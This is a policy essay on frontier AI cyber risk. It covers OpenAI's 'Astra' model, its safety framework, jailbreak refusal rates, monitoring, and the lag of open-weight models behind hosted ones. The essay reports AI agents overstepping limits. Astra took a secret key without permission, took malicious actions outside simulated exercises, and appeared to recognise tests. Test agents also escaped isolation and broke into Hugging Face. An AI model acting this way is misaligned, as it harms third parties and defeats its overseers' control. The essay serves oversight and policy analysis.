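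OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Under its framework, OpenAI can justify a release by arguing that its monitoring would stop malicious users "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm", which is close to the access rule. The framework does not define how much harm is unacceptable. It also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. This is reasonable when attackers can use the competitor's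 model instead, but it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on less careful companies.

### How Astra crossed the threshold

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The score may overstate Astra's ability, because its training data may have included information about the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra exploited these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

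The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, along with some common tools. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary account into one with full control in 12 hours or less.

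The security firm Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating also involved some judgement, because its definition requires "many" systems and Astra's results covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI was right to lean towards the higher rating, since a failed test may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model.

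### The 27-day delay

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

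OpenAI had also stopped some training because its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Smaller runs then resumed under tighter controls, while the largest waited until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, and the company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

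It is hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It stopped some work and continued the rest. Its 2025 framework requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model, which it may have done by early August. But the framework itself sets no standard for those safeguards. OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it was still describing a revision as future work. Outsiders therefore could not compare Astra's safeguards with a standard published in advance. They had to rely on OpenAI's own conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient and on a summary of the internal report behind it.

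OpenAI left most of Astra's advanced hacking functions out of the general release. It gave them first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in the vetted Daybreak Blue tier. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate a flaw) with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with Blue access. Someone who stole a Blue account could therefore get much more help with such exploits than an ordinary user can.

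### What a 91.5 per cent refusal rate means

OpenAI tested how well Astra resists jailbreaks by giving it a fixed set of hostile requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because other AI models wrote the requests to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. But OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. Both percentages also exclude the classifiers used in the real service, so the share of attacks that succeed against the whole service should be lower.

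A determined attacker does not stop after one refusal. If each attempt independently has an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = about 59 per cent

A refusal rate above 90 per cent does not keep out a patient attacker, but the improvement still helps because each refusal gives the company a chance to notice the account. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, an attacker would get about 11 refusals before the first success with Astra, and only one or two with Sol.

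OpenAI uses such signals to treat some accounts more strictly. If OpenAI judges an account risky, Astra refuses most dual-use hacking requests that it would grant to other users, and the monitors consider more of the account's activity together. This is a sensible response to people who split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several conversations. However, the stricter treatment begins only after something has raised suspicion, and a new account, or one stolen from a respectable company, starts with a clean record.

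OpenAI also had testers attack the model and its other safeguards together. Four outside firms could see at which stage the system had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. The tests suggest that breaking Astra's safeguards takes skill and time, but they cannot show how likely a foreign intelligence service would be to succeed if it had months to try.

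The safeguards also interrupt honest users. OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

### Monitoring the model as well as the user

Misuse monitoring looks for people who ask for forbidden things. But Astra can also work for hours on a task with little supervision, and may do something harmful that nobody asked for. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked why a program was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the running service and used it to read messages, without asking permission. Arms control has no close equivalent to this problem, since missiles don't take actions beyond their instructions.

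OpenAI compared the two models on 54,218 tasks based on its own employees' programming work. Its monitor flagged 34 serious unauthorised actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such flags. Most customers' work differs from that of OpenAI's engineers, so the rate in customers' use could be higher or lower.

UK AISI tested for worse behaviour by placing Astra in simulated hacking exercises where an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to add harmful code to someone else's open-source project. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. No real system was involved, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might act differently with real targets. But the results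 suggest that customers take a larger risk when they give Astra vague limits.

OpenAI therefore monitors all external work in which Astra uses tools, such as running programs or browsing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes a lot of computing power. The monitor reads the conversation and the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the task if it detects something serious. It runs alongside the model instead of approving each step first, so Astra may do harm before the monitor intervenes. Some requests from customers' own software contain nothing that links them to earlier ones. The monitor can still flag these requests and warn the customer, but it cannot assemble the full sequence of requests or pause the work automatically.

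### When a stronger model is harder to read

OpenAI also found that the reasoning Astra writes down as it works is a less reliable guide for monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's was.

Seismologists became better at detecting nuclear tests over the years, but with Astra, one of OpenAI's main instruments became less reliable just as the model became more dangerous. Under the access rule, OpenAI should have narrowed access unless another safeguard made up the difference. Its main reason for releasing Astra widely anyway was that the model behaves better than Sol and is more likely to respect restrictions. This may be true, but it is a prediction about the model's conduct, and the access rule depends on whether anyone would detect bad conduct in time.

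The prediction also depends on tests that Astra may recognise. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at another. A model may behave better when it recognises a possible test than it does in real use. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

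Less informative written reasoning is a smaller problem for detecting misuse by people, because detection systems rely mainly on requests, answers and signals inside the model. The loss matters most in long tasks, where a model takes hundreds of ordinary-looking actions and only its reasoning would reveal their purpose. A company can compensate by restricting what the model can access or by requiring a person to approve important steps, but both make the model less useful.

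OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, but it has not yet said what the limit is. It should publish the limit before its next major model is ready, because a company that chooses one afterwards will be tempted to set it just below that model's score.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July break-in, which did not involve Astra, happened during OpenAI's own hacking tests, for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

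OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, its customers were using a safer system than its researchers were.

Before the incident, OpenAI's internal monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now covers all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, which may be too long if it works quickly. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being watched.

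In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI had used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in these defences, and the models found ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is better for OpenAI to find such weaknesses itself, but the results also show how hard it is to contain a model with these abilities.

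On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages: research, internal use and customer use. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem, which may be much longer.

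### Why a rule about release is not enough

A rule that controls only release misses the danger a model can pose before it has any customers. No customer was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has also paused internal use of another new model after incidents.

A model can be more dangerous inside the company than it is after release. It may not have finished its safety training, and the framework calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, since a model that refuses to hack will appear less capable than it is. The company therefore has to run a model in one of its most dangerous forms to find out whether it is too dangerous to release. Delaying release can also lengthen the period in which only the company uses the model. Outsiders who watch only released models are in a similar position to the inspectors in Iraq who checked only declared buildings.

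There are good reasons to have a separate rule for internal use, though they don't justify exempting it. A company has far fewer employees than customers, it can record everything its employees do with a model, and it can switch off its own computers without breaking a contract. It also needs to run dangerous tests to design safeguards. If outsiders had to approve each test, they would slow this work and learn valuable secrets.

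OpenAI largely accepts this. Its framework already requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but that requirement would not have covered the July tests, because Astra was the first model to receive the rating. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls it a long-term aspiration for these documents to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

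Someone outside the company would also have to check such documents. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They may be able to see whether the monitoring works from day to day. But they work at OpenAI's invitation, while IAEA inspectors work under agreements that governments have signed.

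Inside a company, the access rule would let agents use dangerous hacking abilities only where monitors could stop them before they harmed anyone outside. OpenAI's July tests would have failed that standard because the agents reached Hugging Face before anyone stopped them.

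## Open-weight models, which no provider can monitor

OpenAI could at least switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running on its own computers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

### What publication takes away

A company that hosts a model can log requests, block them, suspend the people who send them, and recall the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once it publishes the model's weights, it loses all four options, and UK AISI stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the loss is permanent. If the company discovers a danger a month later, it can publish a safer version, but the users it worries about will keep the old one. Anyone with the weights can also undo the refusal training by retraining the model or suppressing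 the internal signal behind its refusals.

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which could monitor that use. An attacker can choose a host that doesn't, or rent bare servers from a company that knows who is paying but usually does not see the requests.

Both the strict and the workable forms of the access rule allow no access without monitoring, so under either one a developer should not publish a model with a dangerous capability. The rule is flexible only about which capabilities count as dangerous and who detects misuse. For example, a DNA synthesis company or a bank's security team may notice misuse that the developer of a downloaded model cannot see.

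### How far behind the open models are

How much this gap in monitoring matters depends on how good the open models are. Evaluators usually find the earliest hosted model that performed as well as a new open one, then count the months between the two releases. The main recent measurements come from the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*; from UK AISI; and from CAISI, the American testing centre, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI test. All the named models are Chinese. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models.

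| Measured by | Open models | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | 4 months on average | |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | | 6 to 7 months |

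The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The model matched Claude Opus 4.8 at 91 per cent on a public set of science questions, but scored 42 per cent to Opus's 61 on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language.

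The government figures probably understate the open models' hacking ability slightly. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit their best performance, and CAISI tested them with their refusal training in place, which an attacker would remove.

The lag in biology is much less certain. The safety group SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks and found that it refused none of the dangerous ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

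Open models can also improve suddenly. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 known browser flaws and never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best hosted models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

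On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws through practice. The company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Project Glasswing was based on the same idea, but two weeks is no longer than maintainers took, on average, to fix a serious flaw after Anthropic reported it.

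*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in making open models look dangerous, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

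### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They concluded that the models were already widespread and hard to track, and that no American open model competed with them on price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

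Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks one of them would take six months to replace. Both run the models without paying the Chinese developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how far the technology has spread, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

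The chairmen compare this with American phone networks buying cheap equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE despite official warnings. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, an inventory of the AI models inside each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

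These measures deal mainly with dependence on China and would do little about misuse, which the chairmen also describe. In September and October, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An inventory would list what law-abiding companies run, much as a declaration to the IAEA lists what a government admits to having, but the bank attacker would not have reported using the model. An American open model would be just as hard to monitor as a Chinese one.

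*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Chinese industry experts had objected in August that the investigation was politically driven and would raise American companies' costs. They were right about the costs. On tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model of similar ability, cost $12.50.

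### Safeguards that have to work without monitoring

A developer that cannot monitor a model after release can try to find out beforehand how much harm it could do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They gave it a web browser and rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating a biological threat, and they trained it to hack by having it practise on security puzzles.

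Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 model, which the company rated below its High threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

This is the right kind of test because it measures what an attacker could do with the model, not whether the model refuses requests. But it happens once, while attackers can keep working on the same file for years with better methods and tools. It also happens only if the developer chooses to do it. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, according to CAISI.

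Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They attacked these models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

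The filtered models could still use the dangerous material when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker could supply it by connecting such a model to a search engine. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering seems even less promising for hacking, because repairing programs takes most of the knowledge needed to attack them.

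Researchers have also tried to make refusals survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) simulated attacks during training to teach the model to resist them, and reported safeguards that lasted for hundreds of retraining steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to the attack, sometimes only a different random starting point, could defeat such defences.

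Judging by the newest models, little of this has reached practice. The House chairmen say that an attacker can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, and Fasano and colleagues used tricks that did not require changing the model. UK AISI thinks that several methods together could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that none guarantees safety.

### How much time gating buys

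If open models eventually match every restricted model, gating (limiting a model to vetted users) can only buy time. Suppose that an open model matches a gated one after six months, and that defenders need four months to repair the flaws the gated model finds:

time to spare = 6 − 4 = 2 months

If the open model arrives after only three months, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and the defenders are a month short.

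This calculation assumes that defenders start on the day the gated model becomes available, and that attackers have nothing as good until the open model appears but can use it immediately. It also assumes that the open model finds the same flaws, that the repair time includes users installing the updates, and that all the repairs finish on the same day. If defenders instead work at a steady rate, they have repaired three-quarters of the flaws after three months, so gating has still helped even though they need another month to finish.

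UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open models, so a four-month repair period leaves zero to three months to spare. An open model with similar skill at exploits arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, and by Anthropic's account, Project Glasswing had not reduced the risk enough by then. If the lag stays the same, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber would appear between March and June 2027.

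Attackers can also use published fixes to find the underlying flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and it built working exploits from eight of them. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could do this for about $1,000 per exploit, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months because some people update late. Keeping a report private does not help much if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix. Defenders may therefore gain more from installing updates faster than from another month of gating.

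Gating may also lengthen the lag, since competitors find it harder to copy a model they cannot query. The House chairmen say that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If they are right, closing the accounts used for copying gives defenders more time and also protects the companies' business.

A six-month lead would help less in biology, where protection cannot be sent out as a software update. A new vaccine or better ventilation in public buildings may take years, so six months would cover very little of the work. Filtering the training data matters more here, because it might keep dangerous biological capabilities out of open models for longer.

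### The case for openness

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits. It lets outsiders study what happens inside the model without the developer's permission. UK AISI warns about the risks of open weights but depends on them for some of its own safety research.

Open models also protect their users from the provider. Fable 5's customers lost access to it in June, but nobody can withdraw a model that a business has already downloaded. A bank can search its own software for flaws without leaving a list of them on another company's servers. An independent researcher who cannot apply for Daybreak Red can use GLM-5.3 today. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

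The political argument for open models is that without them, a few companies, increasingly guided by the American government, would decide who may use the most powerful tools. Cheap open models limit both the companies' prices and their power to refuse people.

Supporters of restriction can accept most of this and reply that the access rule covers only dangerous capabilities. Airbnb does not need a model that writes exploits to summarise complaints, and most research on how models work does not need one either. This is a good answer for biology, where developers may be able to remove the dangerous capabilities. It is weaker for hacking, because DoorDash's engineers want a model that is excellent at programming, and nobody has shown how to publish one that isn't also useful for attacks.

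The best argument for restriction is that publication cannot be undone, so a developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is should start by hosting it.

### The argument from marginal risk

Defenders of a model's release often argue that only the danger it adds should count, so the release changes little if attackers can already do the same things with existing models, textbooks and search engines. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open models, and Anthropic used it when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the Fable 5 result.

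The argument is sound for a model that is no better than those already available, provided the comparison is with tools attackers can use. A hosted model with working safeguards helps an attacker less than an open model of equal ability, so OpenAI's comparison with o3 is a poorer measure of the added danger than its comparison with other open models.

Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten releases makes an attacker 10 per cent more capable than the previous one did, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the attacker ends up about 2.6 times as capable (1.1¹⁰). A fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem because it would not move with each new release.

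The argument does not apply to the first open model to reach a new level of danger, which is the case that matters most. According to CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.3 was such a model for hacking.

A developer can still argue that a competitor would soon have published a similar model. American developers who held back their weights in 2026 did not prevent the release of GLM-5.3, just as American conditions on nuclear fuel did not bind other suppliers. But they may have delayed it, and even a few months' delay in the spread of hacking capabilities can be useful. The most capable open models now come from China, so the length of the delay depends partly on the Chinese government. The House chairmen note that it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such restrictions would probably do more to keep dangerous capabilities out of open circulation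 than a ban on Chinese models in American government contracts.
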